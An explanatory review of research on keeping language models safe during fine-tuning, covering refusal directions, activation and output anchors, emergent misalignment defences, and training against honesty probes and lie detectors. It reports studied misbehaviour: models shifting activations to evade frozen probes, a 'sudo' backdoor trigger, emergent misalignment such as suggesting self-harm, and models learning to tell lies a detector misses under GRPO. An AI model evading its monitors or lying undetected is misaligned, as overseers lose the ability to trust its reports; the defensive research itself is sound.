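If safety depends on a few sensitive directions, a small movement along them can badly damage it. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026) studied this in guard models, which screen requests before another model sees them. They fine-tuned three of these models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and measured how far the activations moved within a 32-dimensional subspace associated with safety.

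A limit on total movement would not have distinguished between two fine-tuned versions of WildGuard, a guard model with about 7 billion weights. They had moved almost the same distance from the original model, 17.21 and 17.17, but differed in how well they resisted attacks. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% against the version with ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.6% against the version trained with a penalty on movement in the safety subspace.

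The most extreme result was for Granite Guardian, an IBM guard model with about 2 billion weights, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models concentrate safety in fewer directions than general models do, which makes them efficient but brittle.

The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. The refusal rates come from 20 prompts and a keyword search, and LlamaGuard's rate rose from 5% to 15% after fine-tuning. Granite Guardian was the smallest of the three models, so size could explain the difference. Fine-tuning may also have broken Granite Guardian as a whole, since afterward none of its replies counted as a refusal or a harmful answer, and the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero.

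### Evidence that safety gradients are concentrated

Several measurements suggest that refusal depends on a small number of directions in the weights. *Safety at One Shot* computed the gradient of a single safety example and split each layer's gradient matrix into components, ranked by size. In four models, the 20 largest components accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared length. Moving a damaged model's weights along 20 such components restored its refusals.

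Much of this concentration comes from using one example. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of one simple component per token, so a one-line question with a short refusal produces only a few components, whatever the question is about.

The overlap between different examples is more informative. The main directions of a single general refusal overlapped with those of a whole batch by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. These scores still need to be compared with a random baseline, because a large enough subspace contains most of any small subspace by chance.

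Repair also depended on the choice of example. After harmful training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 95.2% of test prompts. Training it on one general refusal reduced this to 0.3% or less, but training it on a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Refusals on different topics therefore push the weights in similar but not identical directions.

Comparisons with other abilities, like the one by Zhang and colleagues that led to SPF, are stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues found that the leading directions held 49% of the measured Fisher information for refusals and 27% for science questions, using 100 examples of each. But refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, while science answers vary. Another behaviour with a stock reply would be a better control for testing whether the concentration comes from safety or repetition.

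### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether any directions in the weights affect safety alone. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the base weights and the aligned weights and ranked the directions in that difference by size. They repeated this with models they had trained only on safe answers, in case ordinary alignment mixed safety with other skills.

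They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples and kept only the part of each update that lay in the leading directions. This preserved more of the improvement in maths than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harm. The leading directions strongly affect behaviour whatever the models are trained on.

Removing the leading directions of the update didn't reduce harmfulness without also reducing maths accuracy either. On a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, both fell together as Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the update. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

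They also compared the main directions of different updates. If a safety subspace existed, alignment training and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly. But the greatest overlap was between harmful and maths training in the aligned models, and between safety and maths training in the models trained only on safe answers.

These results fit the earlier comparison, where two methods that rely on alignment directions, AsFT and SafeLoRA, kept a small Qwen model as safe as before but left it unable to learn maths. The results don't rule out every possible safety subspace, because Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how far the weights had moved, and a small movement in a sensitive direction can matter more than a large one elsewhere. They also applied their projections once, after training, so the results provide little evidence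 about methods that correct each update.

### How both findings can hold

A behaviour can depend on only a few directions that other behaviours also use. Suppose refusal depends only on weight x, while maths depends equally on x and y. Refusal is then concentrated in one of two directions, as the gradient studies find. But x isn't a safety direction, because maths also uses it, as Ponkshe and colleagues find. If the maths update is (1, 1), blocking all movement along x protects refusal but loses half of the first-order progress in maths.

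How much a method interferes with learning a task depends on how it uses the sensitive direction. If training on maths pushes x in the direction that strengthens refusal, there is no reason to block it. SafeGrad and SPF remove only the part of an update that conflicts with safety, whereas removing a whole subspace blocks movement both ways. A conflict-based method can therefore interfere less than the subspace experiments suggest, though it still interferes when the task requires moving x in the direction that weakens refusal.

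A model's activations can reveal which requests are harmful even if no subspace is reserved for them. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of activations on maths prompts and on two collections of harmful prompts. The harmful collections didn't always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts, so the researchers found no subspace reserved for harmful requests. But two groups of points can span the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line, and linear probes in the SaLoRA experiments did distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The directions that separate them can drift during fine-tuning, so a probe trained at the start may become less accurate.

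## Experiments that hold activations or outputs in place

The methods so far mostly restrict how the weights move, but a developer cares about the weights only because they affect what the model does. An alternative is to record the original model's activations or outputs on certain inputs and penalise departures from them during training. The developer then doesn't need to know which weights matter. The record also stays valid as the weights change, whereas a gradient is accurate only near the weights where it was computed. SafeGrad's KL loss penalises changes in outputs this way, and Peng and colleagues combine an activation penalty with a limit on weights.

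Such a penalty constrains only the quantity it measures, and only on the inputs used to compute it. Like AsFT's penalty, it is also soft, so the model can end up some distance from where it started.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activation. To find the refusal direction, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. They average the activations in each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length 1.

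Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the harmful average is (4, 2), and the harmless average is (1, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction r is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation x onto r is r·x, which is 2 for x = (2, 1).

Earlier research found that strengthening this direction in the activations makes a model refuse, and that removing it makes the model more likely to comply.

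In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed the refusal direction at several points while fine-tuning three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The direction drifted throughout training, most sharply in the first epoch, and the drift was always strong in the layers near the output. Drift alone doesn't prove that refusal is failing, because later layers could respond to the new direction as they did to the old one, so they tested whether less drift would mean fewer unsafe answers.

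### Holding one number per layer

Before training starts, the ProCon method records the projection r·x at every layer for every token of every training answer. During training, it adds a penalty proportional to the change in each projection. If an activation moves from (2, 1) to (6, −2) in the example above, its projection is still 2, so there is no penalty. Training can therefore change activations freely in any direction perpendicular to r.

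Du and colleagues trained on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. A light penalty throughout the run reduced the damage. A penalty about ten times stronger reduced it further but lowered task accuracy. They got better results by applying the strong penalty only during a warm-up, and adding 1,000 safety examples improved results further. Ordinary training data lies almost entirely on the harmless side of the refusal direction, so without these examples the penalty has little data to act on at the harmful end.

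The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful prompts. Task accuracy stayed within about one point of that of ordinary fine-tuning in every case.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty | Warm-up | Warm-up and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
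| Qwen2-7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

On Llama-2, the safety examples alone gave 35.3%, so the penalty contributed to the final 12.9%. The other two models lack this comparison, so the safety examples may account for most of Llama-3's fall from 37.9% to 9.2%. A test with a random direction, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran for GuardSpace, would also show how much the choice of direction matters.

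The warm-up version is poorly suited to keeping a safety property fixed at every step, because it applies the full constraint only during the warm-up. Without safety examples, the warm-up took about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen, followed by ten epochs with no constraint. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up changed the attack success rate by about three points at most, sometimes increasing it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the early updates, but the method would not stop a later update from damaging refusal.

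### Drift from checkpoint to checkpoint

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) protects several refusal directions at each layer instead of one. It freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning. The penalty is the squared length of the part of each edit that lies in the subspace of refusal directions, so it applies equally to edits that weaken refusal and edits that strengthen it. The protection is incomplete because an edit that avoids the protected directions in one layer can still affect them in later layers, which mix directions together.

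The paper follows both the activations and the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through a training run, which most papers in this area don't do. "Alignment" in the table is the cosine similarity between a harmful prompt's activation and its projection onto the original refusal subspace. Its square is the fraction of the activation's squared length that lies in that subspace, so when alignment falls from 0.91 to 0.63, that fraction falls from 83% to 40%.

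| Checkpoint | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Successful attacks, ordinary fine-tuning | 7% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 31% | 41% |
| Alignment, RefusalGuard | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Successful attacks, RefusalGuard | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

RefusalGuard slowed the drift but didn't stop it. The attack success rate rose at every checkpoint, including the last. The ordinary run appears to use the same editing modules with no penalty, since its final figures match those of a separate run with the penalty weight set to zero. The paper doesn't state which data the two runs used.

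Any two quantities that change steadily during training will seem related, so the table can't show that the loss of alignment causes the unsafe answers. Varying the penalty's strength gives better evidence. As its weight rose from 0 to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the final attack success rate fell from 41% to 27%, 17%, 12%, 9% and 7%. The 7% rate equals the starting level, but the model's task score fell from 78.1% to 74.9%.

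After training on harmless medical questions, AdvBench attacks succeeded 35% of the time with LoRA and 4% with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard answered 77.5% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 79.2% for LoRA. After training on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 70.5% of the time with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RefusalGuard's safety constraint, because LoRA changes the weights and RefusalGuard doesn't.

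### Harmful behaviour with little overall drift

A simpler method, keeping all the activations close to their original values, can fail to preserve safety. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) show this in *Safety Anchor*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the distance between its activations and the original model's across all layers. Between updates 120 and 480, the average distance stayed at about 35, while the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless training on film reviews, without the penalty, moved the activations by more than this distance.

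A similar test with a penalty on the weights gave the same result. The harmful score rose from 8% after 60 updates to 73% after 600, although the distance from the original weights barely changed (0.90 and 0.88). As Hossain and colleagues found with guard models, the distance moved is a poor predictor of the damage. This is a serious objection to penalties on overall drift, but a weaker one to ProCon and RefusalGuard, which penalise movement in particular directions.

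Lu and colleagues claim more broadly that harmful weight directions are everywhere, and that blocking some of them leaves many others. In eight runs, they trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which is the product of one output vector and one input vector. They fixed the input vector at random values and trained only the output vector. Every run produced a harmful score above 65%, and the eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to each other.

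That last finding is weaker than it looks. The similarity between two such weight changes equals the similarity of their input vectors times that of their output vectors. Random input vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the product is close to zero even if all eight runs learned the same output vector. The runs may have changed the model's activations in much the same way. If so, a constraint on those activations could have stopped all of them.

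### Holding the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues' own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the activation that leaves the final layer, also called the last hidden state. The model computes the score of each possible next token t as

score(t) = h·w_t

where h is the last hidden state and w_t is a fixed vector for that token. If h doesn't change on a given prompt, neither does the probability of any first token, whatever has happened in the earlier layers. SBR records h for a few harmful "anchor" prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and penalises the squared distance from the recorded value.

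With 10% harmful training data and eight anchors, SBR lowered the average harmful score over four tasks from 70.7% to 5.7%. The average task score was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% without a defence. In one test, a single anchor lowered the harmful score to about 6%. SBR stayed effective throughout a 50-epoch run, whereas the harmful scores of competing defences passed 30% within ten epochs.

The choice of layer made a large difference. When Lu and colleagues moved the penalty to layer 2, the harmful score was 76.8%. It was 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Training can change any layers after the constrained one so that they turn the same activations into a compliant answer, which fits Guo and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning does much of its damage in the last layers.

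Du and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On Llama-2, the attack success rate was 48.3% when they applied their penalty, ProCon, only to the last layer, and 28.8% when they applied it to all layers. But ProCon holds one number per layer, on the training answers, while SBR holds the whole activation, on harmful prompts. With only one number held in the last layer, the activation can still move towards compliance in thousands of other directions.

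One anchor can protect against a surprisingly wide range of requests. Lu and colleagues found that the last hidden states of other harmful prompts were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor's, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. Holding the anchor's state in place may therefore hold nearby states in place too. SBR also resisted a hidden trigger. When the harmful training examples all ended in the word "sudo", prompts with that ending got harmful answers 65.7% of the time without a defence and 4.7% with SBR.

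The distance comparison used film-review sentences as its harmless prompts. These sentences differ from harmful questions in format as well as content. A fairer comparison would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, because the penalty is most likely to cause unnecessary refusals on those.

### Holding the probabilities of safety-related tokens

Constraints on outputs act on the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, argue that only a few tokens need protection. They had a safety-trained Qwen model answer harmful prompts. At each position in its answers, they compared the probability it gave every token with the base model's. They took the 50 tokens with the largest average increase as the "safety tokens". The top ten included "I", "cannot", "Such" and "provide".

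One experiment tested the 50 safety tokens by changing their scores directly while the base model wrote its answers. Raising the scores of all 50 lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. These tokens are therefore enough to produce refusals, but the model can often avoid a harmful answer without them.

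Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that compares the two models' probabilities within this set of tokens, at every position of every training answer. It gives the most weight to the tokens whose probabilities safety training raised most. Because of this weighting, PACT doesn't hold the probabilities exactly where they were. If the original model gives two safety tokens equal probability and their weights are 3 and 1, the penalty pulls the new model towards 75% and 25%.

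PACT also changes the record it compares against. When a training answer is harmful, the original model reads the harmful opening before it predicts the next word, so it too becomes less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore blend in a second prediction, which the original model makes without seeing the user's prompt. Adding this prediction mattered more than the choice of tokens. The table shows attack success on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B after training on AG News with 10% harmful data, as Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one by one.

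| Penalty | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| KL on safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| Plus weights for the tokens | 51.5% |
| Plus predictions made without the prompt | 10.5% |
| Plus less use of those predictions later in the answer | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens gained only four points. The experiment does not show whether a penalty on the whole vocabulary would work as well with the improved record.

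The attack success rate on HarmBench was 7% before training, about 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 13.5% to 29.5% on three tasks with the full method. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 9.5% to 0%, while Gemma-2-9B rose from 0% to 14.5%. Wang and colleagues also tracked the scores of the safety tokens at the first four positions of the answer over five epochs. The scores stayed much closer to their original values than in ordinary training, but they declined gradually.

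### Holding the whole refusal

A model can begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a Qwen coding model that they had fine-tuned on harmful programming examples. They grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. Even when that probability was above 0.9, 22 of 32 replies gave harmful content, and when it was between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 of 68 did. Methods that protect only the first token, such as SBR, can miss this failure.

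Their defence, SafeHold, uses eight harmful prompts and adds two terms to the task loss:

- a KL penalty that keeps the probabilities of the first token close to the original model's
- an ordinary training loss on a complete refusal of two sentences, the same for every prompt

The two terms conflict slightly, because the KL penalty keeps the original mixture of openings while the training loss favours one opening. Using both still gave fewer successful attacks than using either alone, for all 15 combinations of model and test.

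The training data consisted of 300 examples, all harmful. After 600 updates with no defence, five models complied with an average of 95.1% of requests for malicious code. With SafeHold, they complied with 23.1% and refused only 2.7% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't.

Tian and colleagues also measured the probability that a model opens with a refusal. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 in the original models, from 0.03 to 0.07 after undefended training, and from 0.34 to 0.77 after training with SafeHold. The defended models kept much of their tendency to refuse, but not all of it, and they still complied with nearly a quarter of the requests.

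SafeHold's average attack success rate was 24 to 71 percentage points lower than those of five other defences, including SBR. SBR must therefore have averaged at least 47% in this comparison, although its harmful score was about 6% in its own paper. Tian and colleagues used only harmful data, a learning rate 20 times higher and requests for malicious code, any of which could explain the gap.

A further measurement supports the routing account of Guo and colleagues. Tian and colleagues took three models that complied with about 97% or more of harmful requests after training, and trained a new probe on the late layers of each. The probes could still rank a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time, so the models retained information about harmfulness, though not necessarily in its original form. A method that preserved only this information would have preserved very little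 refusal.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can damage properties other than refusal. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For example, the model might suggest self-harm when someone asks for everyday advice.

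Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers in programming, law, medicine and security. A judge model then graded the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field. A good defence should prevent bad answers to general questions but still let the model learn what the data teaches, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to want unusual behaviour in one area.

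The KL penalty in this comparison discourages any change in the model's predictions on the training data itself. The feature-distance penalty does the same for activations in every fifth layer.

Another defence uses a persona vector, which researchers compute much like the refusal direction. They collect the model's answers when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful, then subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones. Kaczér and colleagues added this "evil" vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. They also tried mixing 5% ordinary examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does.

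The table shows percentages of answers, averaged over the four fields.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

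The feature-distance penalty had no effect, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that overall drift is a poor target for a constraint. The KL penalty and the persona vector prevented most of the broad misalignment, but the models also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. The selected examples avoided this problem, but the models' answers were more often incoherent. All figures come from single runs.

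The KL penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which symbols such as + and × exchange meanings. On the three versions with exchanged symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0% or 1%. The penalty penalizes departures from the original model's predictions whether they are dangerous or required by the task. But the effect depends on the task. On questions in Faroese, which the original model couldn't answer at all, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

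Persona vectors did badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%, and training with a KL penalty raised it to 87.7%. Training with the persona vector left accuracy at 66.0% at a low strength and reduced it to 38.3% at a higher one. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the added vector makes those answers worse.

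### Adding, subtracting or removing a persona

A simplified example with one number illustrates how adding an "evil" vector during training can prevent bad behaviour. Let *a* be the amount of the bad persona that the weights themselves produce, starting at 0, and suppose that the training data is easiest to fit when the later layers receive an amount of 1.

| Steering during training | What the later layers receive | *a* after training |
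|---|---|---|
| None | *a* | 1 |
| Add 1 | *a* + 1 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 | *a* − 1 | 2 |

If the trainer adds the persona vector during training, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't push the weights to produce the persona. When the trainer removes the vector afterward, the persona goes with it. Subtracting the vector during training is worse, though it looks safer, because it pushes the weights to produce more of the persona to compensate, and the excess remains when the steering stops.

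Kaczér and colleagues tested only adding the vector, so the result for subtracting it is a prediction of this simple model, not a measurement.

Concept ablation removes the component along the persona direction, so the later layers receive 0 whatever *a* is. Changing *a* then has no effect on the loss, and the data can affect the model only through other directions. This avoids the overcorrection that subtraction would cause, but training can still produce the same behaviour in another way, as it did when Lu and colleagues constrained a middle layer.

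Adding a persona vector also creates a problem for any model that acts while it learns. The model is safe without the vector, but the vector may be switched on when the model acts during reinforcement learning. The model could therefore behave badly throughout training even if every checkpoint passed a safety test with the vector removed.

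## Experiments that train with honesty probes and lie detectors

A judge can usually recognise a refusal from the text alone, but to recognise a lie it must also know what is true or what the model believes. Many researchers therefore use probes to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. A probe reduces an activation to a single number, much as projection onto the refusal direction does, and a developer could try to keep that number fixed during training.

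### Why a steady reading doesn't guarantee honesty

To fit a linear probe, researchers run the model on answers labelled honest or dishonest and record the activation h at one layer. They then look for weights w and an offset b that make

z = w·h + b

negative for honest answers and positive for dishonest ones. The usual measure of a probe's quality is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random dishonest answer a higher reading than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

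Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x and y. Honest answers lie near (1, 1), dishonest answers lie near (3, 3), and the probe is z = x + y − 4. Its dividing line, where z = 0, runs midway between the two groups. The table shows two ways training could move the activations while the line stays fixed.

| | Honest answers | Dishonest answers | Old probe's readings | New probe that separates them |
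|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | −2 and 2 | x + y − 4 |
| Both groups shift | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | −5 and −1 | x + y − 1 |
| The difference turns | (0, 2) | (3, −1) | −2 and −2 | x − y − 1 |

After the shift, the old probe classifies every answer as honest. It still gives dishonest answers a higher reading than honest ones, so its AUROC is unchanged and a new threshold would correct the errors. After the turn, the old probe gives every answer a reading of −2, so no threshold can separate honest answers from dishonest ones. A developer who held the reading at −2 would see no change even if the model began to lie in every answer.

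Training against a probe encourages the model to shift its activations in ways that evade the probe. The model can lower the probe's reading this way or by becoming more honest, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested how much this matters. Its harmfulness experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusal direction removed, both of which readily comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers.

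At each training step, the model answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe scores every token of the answers. The loss is

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL divergence

The first term is a hinge loss. A token with a reading of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while a token at −1 or below adds nothing, so the term stops affecting activations already well inside the permitted region. The second term, the KL anchor, penalizes KL divergence from the original model on ordinary harmless exchanges.

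In some runs, the researchers kept the probe frozen. In others, they refitted it after every update by running the current model on the same 1,500 labelled answers and training the probe further from its previous weights. In a third version, they fitted a new probe from scratch after each update. They also tried replacing the single linear probe with 16 non-linear ones, all of which had to give a safe reading.

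The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful prompts. StrongREJECT runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request.

| Probe during training | Mistral, one linear | Mistral, 16 non-linear | Llama, one linear | Llama, 16 non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Refitted from previous weights | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
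| Fitted from scratch each time | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The readings for harmful and harmless answers fell together, as in the second row of the two-number example, until the harmful ones crossed the fixed line. Refitting the probe removed most of the harmful answers, and refitting mattered far more than the type of probe.

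The refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but some of that rotation may have little to do with changes in the model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes for the same property on different samples of the same data. The probes' average cosine similarity was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate two groups almost equally well.

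Each run lasted at most 50 updates. Among the checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the model's average performance on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, the researchers chose the one with the least harm on a separate set of prompts. Because the threshold applied to the average, individual scores could fall further. With refitted probes, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 58% to 51%, though that test had only 100 prompts, so part of the difference could be chance.

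### Fewer harmful answers, but few refusals

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' answers to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes. Instead, the models often reinterpreted the request. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, Llama said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained only placeholders. Many answers, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments.

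The hinge loss rewards any text with a safe reading, so it does not favour a clear refusal over an irrelevant recipe or nonsense. A developer who measured only harmfulness would count all three as successes, but a user who asks an innocent question that sounds dangerous could get a useless answer. The study found almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts, but it did not count irrelevant or broken answers, so this result gives little reassurance about models that hardly ever refuse.

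The new safety also disappeared easily. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations for 75 updates, all four lost it. For example, the StrongREJECT score of the model trained with 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had conventional refusal training, went only from 0.11 to 0.12 on the same data. Probe training may have made a small change to a model that still tended to comply, and further training then overrode that change, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

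When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, the original Llama lost its safety too. At those levels, the model trained with 16 refitted probes scored up to 0.20 lower than the original, but was still very unsafe.

### Honesty under pressure

To improve honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, with probes at 16 layers. They measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that records what a model says it believes when asked plainly, then checks whether its answer under pressure to say something else conflicts with that. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones. Average performance on the three general tests stayed close to the original model's.

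The true gains may be smaller. A rate of 63% on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about nine points, and the researchers used the same prompts to pick the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints. All the probes in these runs were refitted, so the experiment doesn't show whether frozen probes would also have failed for honesty.

Part of the gain also comes from the model becoming less willing to argue for a false position on request. When a user asked for a social-media post listing proofs that the earth is flat, the original model wrote one, while a probe-trained model wrote a post debunking them. MASK counts the second post as honest, but someone preparing a lesson on misinformation might have wanted the first. The improvement is clearer in another example. When told to protect an organisation's image and asked a factual yes-or-no question about its conduct, the original model answered falsely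 and the trained one truthfully.

### Whether new probes still work

Training with a probe could improve a model's behaviour and still leave the developer worse off if it made later dishonesty impossible to detect. To check for this, the researchers fitted new linear probes after training. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama before training, and between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. For dishonesty, it was 0.99 before and 0.98 or 0.99 afterwards. New probes could therefore still detect both properties, even in the harmfulness runs where the model had evaded a frozen probe.

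These tests used held-out answers from the datasets the probes were trained on. The results therefore show that the trained model can still represent the difference between honest and dishonest text, but not that a probe would catch a lie the trained model wrote itself. On MASK, where the researchers measured the honesty gains, new probes were much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the original model and 0.72 or 0.69 after training.

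### From adding a property to preserving one

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains safety or honesty into models that lack it. The loss includes no separate task, so the study can't show whether a refitted probe would keep an honest model honest while it learned something else, such as writing legal summaries. It does show that a frozen probe becomes an unreliable measure once a model is trained against it, and a penalty meant to preserve honesty would train the model against the probe in a similar way.

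A hinge loss could suit preservation because it is zero as long as every probe reading stays beyond the margin. It would not affect task training until an activation drifted towards the dividing line, and would then counter the drift. It would still be a soft penalty, and the developer would have to refit the probe often enough to keep the line's meaning the same throughout the run.

Wehner and Fritz ran a closer test of preservation, with discouraging results. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on 10,000 toxic online comments. They wanted the model to learn from the data without becoming more toxic, so they added the reading of a frozen toxicity probe to the loss as a penalty. The share of toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three answers on 100 test prompts, from a single run. Cycling through ten frozen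 probes and raising the penalty's weight as much as a thousandfold gave between 32% and 37%, with no steady improvement.

New probes still detected toxicity after this training, with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.97, so the model had kept the information and the problem was again that the original probe was frozen. No experiment of this kind has yet combined an ordinary task, a model that starts out honest, and a probe refitted throughout the run.

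### Reading the original model instead

The activations a probe reads can't drift if the probe never reads the model being trained. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. One set of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model being trained then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim, and further probes score its response. During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, and their scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

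The reward then depends only on what the trained model writes. Gemma-3-12B became 58% less likely to hallucinate while keeping its scores on standard benchmarks. That figure was measured with the probes running alongside the model and flagging doubtful claims for it to reconsider, so the improvement doesn't come from changed weights alone. Even with a frozen reader, the model can still learn to write false statements that the probes misjudge.

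### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, start from a common weakness of human feedback, which is that a labeller with little time may prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth. Careful labellers would notice the lie but cost more. In their procedure, SOLiD, a lie detector decides which answers the careful labellers see.

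They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. They fitted a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the activations of the original model, and used it to help label the rest. The labellers were simulated, with these rewards:

- a lie that the detector misses: 2
- a truthful answer: 1
- a lie that the detector flags: −1

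The two rewards in a pair set the chance that the simulated labeller prefers each answer. The labeller prefers a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the detector misses the lie, and about 12% of the time if the detector flags it. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences, either with DPO or with a reward model and GRPO.

The most important condition was the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies that it flags. With GRPO and a rate below about 70%, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers. This is more than one would expect from the rewards alone. If the detector flags 65% of lies, a lie chosen at random gets an average reward of 0.35 × 2 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.05, while the truth gets 1. Lying gets a higher reward than the truth only if the model learns which lies the detector misses. It can learn this under GRPO because it tries several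 answers to each question.

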